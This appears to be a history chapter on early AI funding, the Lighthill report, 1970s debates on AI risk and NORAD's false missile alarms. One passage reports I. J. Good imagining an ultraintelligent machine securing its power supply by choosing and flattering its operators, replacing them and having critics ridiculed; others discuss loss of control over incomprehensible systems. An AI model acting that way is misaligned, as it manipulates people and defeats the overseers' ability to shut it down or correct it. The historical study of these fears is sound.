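Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, against the advice of a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. Earlier machines had recognised single words spoken with pauses between them. Roberts wanted a system that could follow ordinary continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended an easier goal of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject.

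Restricting the subject helps because it limits which words can come next. A speaker who can choose freely from 1,000 words can form 1,000⁵, or a million billion, five-word sentences. If the task allows only 30 words at each point, the number falls to 30⁵, or about 24 million.

Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned another five. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation and BBN.

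#### How the Carnegie Mellon systems worked

Carnegie Mellon tried more than one approach. In its HEARSAY systems, separate parts of the program dealt with sounds, words and grammar. In the second version they shared their guesses through a common store of data called a blackboard. DRAGON, by the graduate student James Baker, relied on statistics. For each candidate word it combined two numbers:

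score = (how well the sounds fit the word) × (how likely the word is to come next)

Suppose that a speaker says "enemy" and then something unclear, with these invented figures:

| Candidate | Fit to the sounds | Chance of following "enemy" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| chip | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |
| ship | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |

The sounds alone favour "chip", but "ship" has a score 150 times as high. A real system had to compare whole sentences in this way, without knowing where one word ended and the next began.

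HARPY, DRAGON's successor, put all the sentences the task allowed into one large network of sounds and followed only the most promising paths through it. By the figures usually quoted, it had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and understood about 95 per cent of its test sentences. It came closest to the programme's targets and may have exceeded them. BBN also demonstrated a system, but nobody tested the one SRI and the System Development Corporation built together.

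#### Why the money stopped

DARPA ended the programme in 1976 without funding the second five years. The National Research Council attributes this to a dispute about the tests. The organisers had not agreed at the start exactly how to measure performance, so some researchers and some of DARPA's own managers could conclude that the programme had missed its objectives. Marvin Denicoff of ONR gives a more political explanation in Telepolis. He says that Heilmeier doubted the whole of AI and asked the Jasons, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, to review it. By Denicoff's account, Heilmeier gave up trying to eliminate the field after a bitter fight and settled for "one pound of flesh", the speech programme.

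Denicoff supported AI research, so he had reason to see the decision as an attack on the field. But his account and the Council's are compatible, because a director who wanted to cut something would naturally choose a programme whose results were in dispute. The managers learned from the argument about testing, and when DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, they agreed the evaluation methods with the researchers beforehand.

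Neither explanation concerns danger, although Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT was objecting in these years that speech recognition would make surveillance easier. Licklider did mention a problem that later worried critics of AI when he explained why he was sorry that the project had ended. He recalled a hunch that speech might be the first problem a computer would understand before people did, because the solution would consist of too many small pieces, and then "even the owner of the machine won't understand it". Wiener had feared that people would understand a machine too late to stop it, whereas Licklider was imagining one that they might never understand.

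### Lighthill and the supposed collapse

Haigh writes that Britain's Science Research Council commissioned James Lighthill's 1973 report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain. He opposed funding an ambitious science of machine intelligence that claimed to unite the two, and he was especially critical of robotics.

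A civilian council could therefore be as hard on AI as a military agency, and for much the same reason. Michie's laboratory lost support because the sponsor did not believe its promises. Neither the Mansfield Amendment nor the military played a part. Lighthill was a distinguished applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, as his critics emphasized. But an outsider could sensibly ask his main question, which was whether success on a narrow problem showed any progress towards general intelligence.

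The report also affected American funding. According to the National Research Council, it led the Defense Department to set up its own panel, which included some leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. Heilmeier received the panel's conclusions while he was still a senior Pentagon research official. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI, and into work with a definite military mission.

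Many histories describe the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter". Haigh doubts that there was a general collapse. SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the main American computing society, had 1,241 members when Lighthill reported, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, growth of about 23 per cent a year during the supposed worst period. Its parent society grew by less than 50 per cent from 1969 to 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977.

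SIGART membership measures interest rather than funding, since a student with no grant could join. Haigh accepts that the few laboratories that depended on DARPA may have suffered, but points out that their members were also the people most likely to write memoirs and give speeches, so their troubles may have come to represent the whole field's. The Council's finding that funding for the three largest laboratories hardly fell is another reason to doubt a collapse. SRI's robotics group and Michie's laboratory did lose support, but elsewhere sponsors changed what they wanted for their money more than how much they gave.

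### Dangers that Congress did regulate

The research provisions of the 1969 and 1970 laws dealt with the purpose of research and who should pay for it. Section 205 of the 1970 Act recommended that the government support more basic science and that a larger share of the money come through the National Science Foundation. Neither law's research provisions required anyone to consider the dangers of intelligent machines, though a senator may have mentioned those dangers in debate.

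Congress did attach safety conditions to other military spending in the same two laws. The 1969 Act required the Secretary of Defense to inform the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare before the armed forces moved lethal chemical or biological agents to or from bases in the United States, or tested them there in the open air. The latter could ask the Surgeon General to review the hazards and recommend precautions, which the armed forces had to adopt unless the President overruled them. The 1970 Act held back $283 million for the F-111 aircraft until it had passed a programme of structural tests.

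Congress therefore already had precedents for requiring an outside review of hazards and proof of reliability before purchase. Wiener's fears were a reason for something like the outside review, and later critics of military software would want something like the proof of reliability. Congress applied neither requirement to AI in 1969, which is not surprising, because nerve gas could kill people immediately, while the AI laboratories had a chess program and an unfinished robot to show. Military computers that helped direct air defence would have been a more obvious subject for such rules.

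ARPA's managers did not ask the question either, as far as their procedures show. They had to describe a project's work, the broader problem it belonged to and its possible military application. They later added milestones and Heilmeier's questions. Licklider and Denicoff later recalled quarreling with Heilmeier about whether AI was useful.

The Mansfield Amendment did not prevent ARPA from studying how people could keep control of capable machines. ONR's list of military functions for the section 203 review included "command control", so a project on how a commander could supervise a learning machine should have passed even the strict test. The law may also have given the protesters more to worry about. They had wanted universities to do less for the military, and the law did push some research out of the Pentagon's budget, but researchers who kept their military funding now had to explain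 in writing what their work would do for the armed forces.

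## 1970 to 1983: researchers debate the risks among themselves

### The *Life* article on Shakey

In 1970 *Life* magazine published Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a long article about SRI's robot Shakey. Darrach described watching the robot roll down a corridor at about four miles an hour and look into each room until it found a wooden block on a platform. He wrote that it then pushed a ramp into place, drove up and knocked the block off. He also quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years", which would educate itself to the level of a genius within a few months. Writers often cite the forecast to show how much early AI researchers promised.

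Darrach's article is poor evidence of what Minsky thought. Muehlhauser reports that Minsky denied making the forecast, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project, said the laboratory was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. He added that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could work on the Moon for months without instructions, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

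Minsky's denial does not settle the matter by itself, because a scientist embarrassed by a forecast has a motive to disown it. He was certainly optimistic, writing in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But a generation is much longer than eight years, and Raphael's account gives a separate reason to distrust Darrach.

The article did bring the problem of control to a mass readership. Darrach suggested that the Defense Department might have to let machines plan more of its strategy and tactics because they would be faster and cheaper. He also asked why people could not just unplug a computer that got out of control, and credited Minsky with the answer that a country that switched off its defence system would be at the mercy of the Russians. The argument is a good one, whether or not it was Minsky's. An owner who depends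 on a machine and fears a rival may not dare to turn it off, even if the switch works.

### Good's proposed association

In the same year, I. J. Good argued that the switch might not work at all. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he repeated his prediction of an ultraintelligent machine and called for an association to deal with the dangers. In passages that lukeprog quotes, he conceded that the chance of building the machine soon might be small, but he thought the effects, good or bad, would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

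Good imagined how a machine might protect its power supply. It could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its critics ridiculed as "Ludditeniks". It would never need to use force against the operators, because people would be following its advice. Good concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

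Alongside his warnings, he mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation. He also argued that a world of unconscious machines with no people left would be better than a society where most people lived in misery, because he gave the first a value of zero and the second a negative value.

The association Good proposed would have cost little, and nobody would have had to stop work to join it. But he proposed it in the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, where ARPA's programme managers were unlikely to see it. In 1982 he was still considering whether people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical. They would have to trust its answers before they knew whether its ethics were any good.

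### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Good's friend Donald Michie was already arranging a meeting on the same subject. The two had worked together at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and Michie now ran the AI department at Edinburgh. He approached the Rockefeller Foundation in August 1970, and it hosted the five-day meeting in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, its conference centre on Lake Como, Italy. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructs what happened from the foundation's files and Michie's papers.

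Ten men took part. Two had worked for the Pentagon: Robert Taylor, who had run ARPA's computing office and was now at Xerox, and Cordell Green of Stanford. The others were Michie, John McCarthy, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University, Daniel Bobrow of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. Balfour came as a "lay assessor" and was the only panel member with no background in machine intelligence.

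Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also came to the conference. Her husband insisted that she was a genuine member, but the villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the wives, and Green's outline of the discussions left her out. Olson thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

Michie's selection of papers included Good's 1965 article and a new one by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, but not Wiener's warning in *Science*. He relied most on a paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had recently left Edinburgh. Gregory argued that a technology's important effects often come from something nobody noticed. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and people there fell ill. He also argued that whether to use a machine as a judge was a moral question, which nobody could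 settle by adding up outcomes. Jacob Bronowski, whom the foundation consulted, said that a conference of this standard would deserve support.

#### What the group feared

Powell found these risks in Green's outline:

- people would lose freedom by transferring decisions to machines
- they would lose control of systems too complex for them to understand
- automatic networks that ran cities would disregard human values
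- computers would help "political megalomaniacs"
- democracies would become tyrannical by using better methods to detect, persuade and coerce their citizens
- countries would compete ruthlessly in machine intelligence

This list covers loss of control and surveillance but not weapons or accidental war, although Michie had included "military dangers" in his plan of April 1971. International competition is the item closest to a military risk. In 1966 a writer named Cade, quoted by lukeprog, had explained why competition might make people give up control. A government that restricted the information its machine received would get worse advice, but if it didn't, it would in effect let the machine run the country, and its rivals would have to do the same or be dominated.

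The group also discussed remedies. Green suggested that the state monitor and control access to large databases, which would hinder a megalomaniac outside the government but not one running it. To prevent loss of control, the group proposed research on programs that could understand other programs. Michie later recommended auditing programs and teaching people to use intelligent systems.

Any funding agency could have paid for the research on understanding programs, but the group did not ask for it. In a conclusion they all signed and sent to the Rockefeller Foundation, the members foresaw "increasingly important social consequences" but wanted to give machine intelligence more time to develop.

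#### Was it too early?

McCarthy told the meeting that it was "too early to speculate". Margaret Boden's history of AI says that he refused to attend for this reason, but Powell found that he attended as a speaker. She calls the group's claim disingenuous, since its members were happy to forecast the future and had just listed its dangers in some detail.

McCarthy made a more serious argument for waiting in the speech he prepared: AI would help people understand the consequences of policies much better than they could in 1972. If that was right, rules made immediately would probably be worse than rules made later. Writing safety rules for Shakey would also have taught a government very little about the machines that worried Good.

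McCarthy's argument for delay is stronger for some dangers than for others. Nobody could test a safeguard against an ultraintelligent machine in 1972, but governments already had databases, and the state could have limited access to them without waiting for better AI. Delay is also risky if people come to depend on a system before they know how to control it. McCarthy's plan depended on people still being free to change course when better advice arrived.

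#### How fear for funding changed the agenda

Michie originally wanted to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". The final title referred to "social implications" instead, which left room for benefits as well as risks. In his letter of April 1971, Michie had described only threats, among them unemployment and damage to people's view of their own intelligence. Green's 1972 outline listed about as many benefits as dangers. The benefits included help for artists and writers, a richer mental life for ordinary citizens and an "overwhelming" contribution to science.

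Between these two documents, Michie learned that the Lighthill report was likely to cost his laboratory money. In February 1972 he wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". Powell suggests that this threat changed Michie's priorities and that he used the meeting partly to defend his field. The evidence for this is mostly the timing. Michie might have broadened the agenda anyway, since a fair discussion of social effects should include some good ones, but he was trying to save his laboratory and had an obvious reason not to hold a conference purely about his field's dangers.

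If Powell is right, Britain's civilian research council affected the discussion of risk without receiving a warning. American researchers also had budgets to protect. McCarthy, for example, depended on ARPA.

#### Michie's attempts to continue

Michie wanted more than the cautious conclusion he had signed. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour told him that the others had shown little support for one. He tried to hold another conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not get enough money or participants.

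He then looked for help outside AI. He invited Michael Hurst, an Oxford historian, and the Labour politician Shirley Williams, who joined the British cabinet in 1974. In 1977 he raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad, and some time before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would cover it. Powell concludes that he could not secure lasting interest within his own field. Williams was a contact in government, but she was responsible for prices and later education, so she did not give him access to the people who funded military AI.

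### What 67 computer scientists expected

Michie had given the participants at Villa Serbelloni a questionnaire about the future, and he sent it to 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. It asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the results:

| Expected time from 1972 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
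| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

(The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Darrach had written that many researchers would say "give us 15 years", but only about a quarter of Michie's respondents expected such a machine within 20. Michie did not ask how confident they were. His respondents were also in or close to the field, and may have been more hopeful than other computer scientists.

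Michie also asked the researchers in his survey whether machines would make human intellectual life wither or improve, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". Most respondents expected the machines to be at least 20 years away, so an ARPA manager on a two-year tour who read the table could reasonably have left the problem to a successor.

### Edmund Berkeley's speech

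Two months after the meeting in Italy, Edmund Berkeley spoke at the 25th anniversary dinner of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, which he had helped to found. According to *On the Procrustean Bed* (Longo, 2013), he told the audience that anyone whose work furthered the military use of computers should quit. He called it a "gross neglect of responsibility" that the association was not investigating whether computer applications were good or evil.

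Many people walked out, led by Grace Hopper, a computing pioneer and naval reserve officer who had worked with Berkeley at Harvard during the Second World War. The toastmaster then proposed a toast to Berkeley as the association's founder, and those who had stayed drank it.

Berkeley was asking people to give up their jobs, far more than the Serbelloni group had asked of anyone. Hopper's walk-out is the closest thing to a military response to Berkeley, but it does not show which of his arguments she rejected.

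### Weizenbaum's case against some uses of computers

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist in conversation, and he was disturbed by how much people read into it. He made a broader complaint in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, published in *Science* (Weizenbaum, 1972).

Weizenbaum contrasted Dendral, a chemistry program based on established theories, with the enormous programs that governments and armed forces also relied on. A chemist who disliked one of Dendral's answers could look up the theory behind it. But programmers had built the enormous programs by combining techniques until they worked. His examples were the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams wrote such programs over many years, and by the time anyone used them, most of the original programmers had left and nobody understood the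 whole system. Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's argument that criticism of a machine might come too late, and wrote that this was already happening.

An invented example shows how a patchwork can mislead its users. Suppose that a program recommends attacking a road when its score is above 20. Originally the score was just the number of vehicles seen. One programmer later added 10 points at night, because observers missed vehicles in the dark. Another added 15 near the site of an earlier attack, because convoys often returned there. If observers see two buses at night near such a site, the score is

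2 + 10 + 15 = 27

The officer in charge sees only that 27 is more than 20. The two corrections supplied 25 of the points, but the people who knew why the corrections were there have left.

Weizenbaum thought that when nobody understood a system, people would make decisions by rules that no one could state. They could not safely revise those rules, because any large change might stop the whole program working. Officials would also stop feeling responsible. They would believe they were still making policy, but would treat "what the machine says" as beyond challenge.

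His evidence was uneven. He cited a report that a programming error had destroyed 117 weather balloons on 11 September 1971, and argued that a similar error in a military command system could launch nuclear missiles. He gave no source for his account of the systems in Vietnam or the Pentagon, although secrecy would have made one difficult to find. He also did not show that these systems had led anyone to make a particular bad decision.

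Weizenbaum addressed computer scientists rather than the agencies that paid them. He wanted the scientists to be modest in their claims, to make the limits of their systems "brilliantly clear" and to refuse some kinds of work. He was especially scornful of the excuse that if one person did not build a system, someone else would.

#### The book of 1976

In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that there were tasks people should not give to computers even if computers could do them. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarises the argument in three steps:

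1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of people and empathy for them.

Weizenbaum saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns because it would not have grown up as a person does. His objection therefore applied to more intelligent computers as well.

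However, the conclusion is hard to apply. Buchanan pointed out that people sometimes want to be treated anonymously, for example when they vote. A computer is also not necessarily worse than the available human. A patient might prefer a program with no empathy to a careless therapist, or to no therapist at all.

### The replies to Weizenbaum

Weizenbaum had accused his colleagues personally, and many of them answered him. Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's AI laboratory held a seminar with him and then wrote *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"* (1976). Kuipers thought "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against AI researchers obscured some important concerns. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who worked on Dendral, was kinder. He called the book a mosaic of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading" in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and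 Human Reason*. *The New York Times* had accepted his review but, as far as he knew, never printed it.

#### McCarthy

John McCarthy's review was the fiercest, and several of its objections are strong. Weizenbaum (1976) goes through the objections one by one in *A Response to John McCarthy*.

McCarthy argued that if a task is wrong, nobody should do it, with or without a computer, and that anyone who objects to using a computer for a worthwhile task must explain what is wrong with doing so. He applied this to psychotherapy, which he and Weizenbaum agreed people sometimes need. If a program could cure them, he asked, why should they have to remain ill? By this reasoning, a critic must name a harm and show that it is worse than the illness.

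Weizenbaum answered that a lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that one has to ask what harm the cure does. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. This is possible, but he offered no evidence that it happened, and researchers could have tested it by treating some patients and asking how they saw themselves.

McCarthy also asked who would decide which tasks were forbidden. Weizenbaum had written that people who know who they are "do not need to ask what they should do". McCarthy found this menacing because he thought that a priesthood would have to apply it to particular cases, and that priests soon gather around any source of power. Weizenbaum protested that he meant the opposite, that people need no experts to tell them what is moral. His reply does not settle cases where two sincere people disagree about whether a program is acceptable,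 and a funding agency would need a rule it could explain to both.

McCarthy believed that science was the only reliable way to find out about the world, and he challenged Weizenbaum to name another. Weizenbaum asked whether science had told McCarthy who his father was. It was a good joke but a weak answer, since McCarthy could have replied that he relied on ordinary evidence, which a blood test might overturn.

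McCarthy weakened his case by attributing Joseph Weizenbaum's book to "new left" politics and to quarrels over jobs at MIT. Weizenbaum called these tactics indecent. Even if McCarthy was right about the motives, they had no bearing on whether anyone understood the Pentagon's programs.

#### Michie

Powell also quotes Michie's review, where he wrote that reason, knowledge and the "technological extension of human powers" were on balance forces for good, and that scientists who agreed would react against Weizenbaum's "demagogy". The words "on balance" matter because Michie had organised a conference on the dangers and knew that technology could do harm. Someone who shares his view could add that refusing to do research can also harm people, such as patients whom a better medical program might have helped.

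Michie also allowed for safeguards, and his proposal to audit programs addressed the problem Weizenbaum had described in 1972. The two men disagreed about whether to build doubtful systems and inspect them or to leave some unbuilt.

#### Buchanan

Bruce Buchanan of Stanford, who had also worked on Dendral, gave the most practical reply. He accepted that programs were often too complex to understand and that managers had handed some of their own responsibility to the programs. His proposed remedy was a program that could show its reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions. A competent manager, in his view, would understand the basis for the program's decisions and be willing to overrule it.

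In the invented targeting program, this would mean printing "2 vehicles, 10 points for night, 15 points for an earlier attack" beside the total, so an officer could see how little the recommendation had to do with the buses. The remedy works only if he has time to read the explanation and the authority to reject the advice, and it would not restrain an officer who wants to attack the buses anyway.

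Buchanan also objected that Weizenbaum's guidelines would rule out too much. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce projects with irreversible effects that they could not fully foresee, but Buchanan argued that almost any important research on energy, transport or communication might have such effects. Weizenbaum's suggestion that scientists need not explain why they stop a line of research troubled Buchanan most. He asked how the public or its representatives could make an informed decision without knowing the reasons.

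Buchanan preferred Wiener's advice to give people the tasks that belong to people and computers the tasks that belong to computers. Wiener had not said how to tell which tasks belong to which, so his advice was less of an alternative to Weizenbaum's position than Buchanan believed. But a sponsor could have funded programs that explain their reasoning, whereas it could have met Weizenbaum's main demand only by cancelling the work.

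### The dispute about speech recognition

The sharpest argument about a defence funder concerned ARPA's speech programme. The University of St Andrews' lecture *And finally …* lists speech recognition as the example in Weizenbaum's book of an application to avoid. Weizenbaum thought a speech recognition system might be too expensive even for a large hospital, but that the Navy might use one to control ships by voice and others might use one to monitor telephones.

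McCarthy read Weizenbaum as claiming that the Defense Department was funding the research to listen to telephone calls. Weizenbaum denied this, replying with McCarthy's own words, "biased, baseless, false". He said he had made two separate claims: that the programme's main sponsor saw it as a long step towards "a fully automated battlefield", and that governments and other large organisations would use the technology for snooping once they had it.

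Some evidence supports at least a milder form of the first claim. DARPA held a meeting on the programme in Washington on 13 November 1975, and the *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* include a section on "Potential Systems for Military Applications". That section shows an interest in military uses, as one would expect from a military agency, but an automated battlefield goes far beyond a ship that obeys spoken orders.

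For the second claim, Weizenbaum cited an August 1975 *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency intercepted nearly all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States and used computers to sort them. He thought it was clear that the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet understand speech. The report did not prove this, since legal limits might have been another reason. But it did show that a government agency was already sorting private messages by machine whenever it could, which made his forecast reasonable.

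McCarthy wanted to defend the Defense Department, which had paid to build his laboratory. He was right that claims about a sponsor's motives need evidence. But Weizenbaum's concern about surveillance applied regardless of anyone's motives in 1971, because a later official could use the same program for a purpose its sponsor had never considered.

### Did anyone warn the Pentagon?

Weizenbaum wrote for scientists and the public. He thought the Defense Department "on the whole bad", so he presumably saw little point in petitioning it. Good wrote for readers of an academic journal, and the Serbelloni group sent its conclusion to a private foundation. Taylor or Green may have told old Pentagon colleagues about the discussion in Italy, but Powell reports no such conversation, and Taylor had already left ARPA.

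The only report of a direct warning is in the *Life* article. Darrach wrote that the Pentagon was paying for most AI research and quoted Minsky as saying of its officials, "I have warned them again and again". Minsky supposedly said he had told them that the field was getting into very dangerous country, but that they did not seem to understand.

Minsky had the opportunity to warn ARPA, because it had supported his laboratory since 1963 and he knew its managers well. If the quotation is accurate, one of the agency's most important researchers repeatedly warned it about intelligent machines. But the quotation comes from the same article as the forecast that Minsky called made up, and Raphael said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary. Muehlhauser collects accounts of Minsky's denial, but they don't show whether he disowned this remark specifically.

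Even if Minsky said it, the quotation contains no official's name, no date and no indication of what he wanted the Pentagon to do. He was also still accepting Pentagon money for the research he reportedly considered dangerous. An official who heard the warning might reasonably have asked whether he wanted the funding to stop.

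## 1979 to 1988: false alarms, missile defence and the limits of software

In 1972 Joseph Weizenbaum had to use the loss of some weather balloons to argue that a programming error could launch nuclear missiles. By the summer of 1980, critics could point to failures in the missile warning system itself.

### How the warning system worked

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, ran the missile warning system from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Satellites detected the heat of rocket engines, and radars tracked the missiles in flight. The designers wanted both because the same false signal was unlikely to appear on both.

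Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the failures and explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that four command posts watched the results: NORAD itself, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon and a reserve post in Maryland. The satellites and one radar system sent their data on submarine-launched missiles directly to all four. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed them and passed on the results.

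A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. When a signal looked suspicious, duty officers held a telephone conference. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences, mostly because natural events can look like a rocket launch to an infrared sensor. They held another 78 about possible threats to North America. A more serious "threat assessment conference" brought in senior commanders. The last step, a "missile attack conference", would have included the President, but nobody had ever called one.

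### A simulated attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack appeared on the live warning screens. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the President would have commanded a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that explanation a distortion.

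The Archive quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, then on the White House staff. Gates wrote that William Odom, a military aide, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that 250 missiles were coming, then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

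Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the incident to Carter in a memo that forms part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). He wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies within a minute. For example, the screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had found none. He said the officers had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. A later summary by the National Security Archive states that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. The two versions are hard to reconcile, and Brown was writing partly to reassure the President.

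Brown praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". He also told Carter that a new rule about connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. But NORAD's investigators never discovered exactly what had gone wrong. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that they could not reproduce the failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

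Test data again passed as real on 5 and 6 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the first day, a radar's computer processed a simulated target as real. On the second, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The officers monitoring the tests recognised both errors at once and no forces reacted. The new precautions had therefore limited the harm, but they had not eliminated the error, although Brown had told Carter they would.

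### Twos in place of zeros

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980 a faulty circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 might become 002 or 200.

On 28 May, false numbers appeared for about six seconds and nobody raised an alert. The alarm of 3 June began at about 2.26 a.m. and lasted half an hour. Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), gives the sequence:

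| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen showed 2 missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed |
| 32 | Officers ended the threat assessment conference |
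| 33 | SAC ended its alert |

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and the posts were seeing different data. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because its crew was still following the procedure for the conference.

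NORAD's own warning screens stayed clear throughout because their information came by another route. Its staff had no display of the messages it sent to everyone else, so they could not see the ones that were alarming SAC.

After the alarm, NORAD installed a software check to stop such messages and ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, the check did not catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

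Engineers blamed a 46-cent chip. They may have been right, but Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests. The false counts also included 9,000 missiles on 28 May and 6 on 6 June, and replacing zeros with 2s cannot produce either number.

The Pentagon responded to these failures. NORAD changed the format of its line checks, added a display of its outgoing messages and built a separate test centre for $16 million. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct data from the sensors.

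*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, looks beyond the chip and describes a network of 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use a standard military computer that was not designed for real-time work, and had overruled NORAD's objections to using it to track objects in space. GAO had criticised this arrangement in 1978, so both NORAD and GAO had warned the people who chose the equipment about unreliable computers before any of the alarms.

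### How serious were the alarms?

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. Starting a bomber's engines was reversible, and an attack required many further steps, all under senior civilian and military control. The senators accepted that there would be more false alarms but wrote of the computers that "we are not controlled by them". GAO was more concerned, testifying to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The false events it was tracking were still occurring at that time.

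The senators were right about what happened, but the false alarms came in fairly calm conditions. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have been more nervous during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. He also thinks that blaming a chip or a tape let officials avoid asking how they had designed the system. Brown wrote that repeated false alarms must not lead officers to ignore a real warning.

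After the first alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, secretly wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The White House and the Pentagon replied sharply, calling his message inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, had more sympathy for Brezhnev. In a note of 16 November (State Department, 1979), he wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him. He asked whether Americans would not worry about a similar Soviet alarm.

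Outsiders knew much less than these officials. Brown promised Carter in June 1980 that the department would be "brutally honest internally" but would make its repairs "with a minimum of publicity". The public did not learn of the 28 May alarm until the Archive published his memo in 2012. Computer scientists who criticised the system therefore had to rely on press reports, the senators' findings and GAO's work.

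### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

In October 1981 computer scientists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and at Stanford started an electronic discussion group, according to the guide to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. They named it Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in 1982 and registered it as a non-profit organisation in early 1983. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace the group to its members' fear of nuclear war fought with the help of computers.

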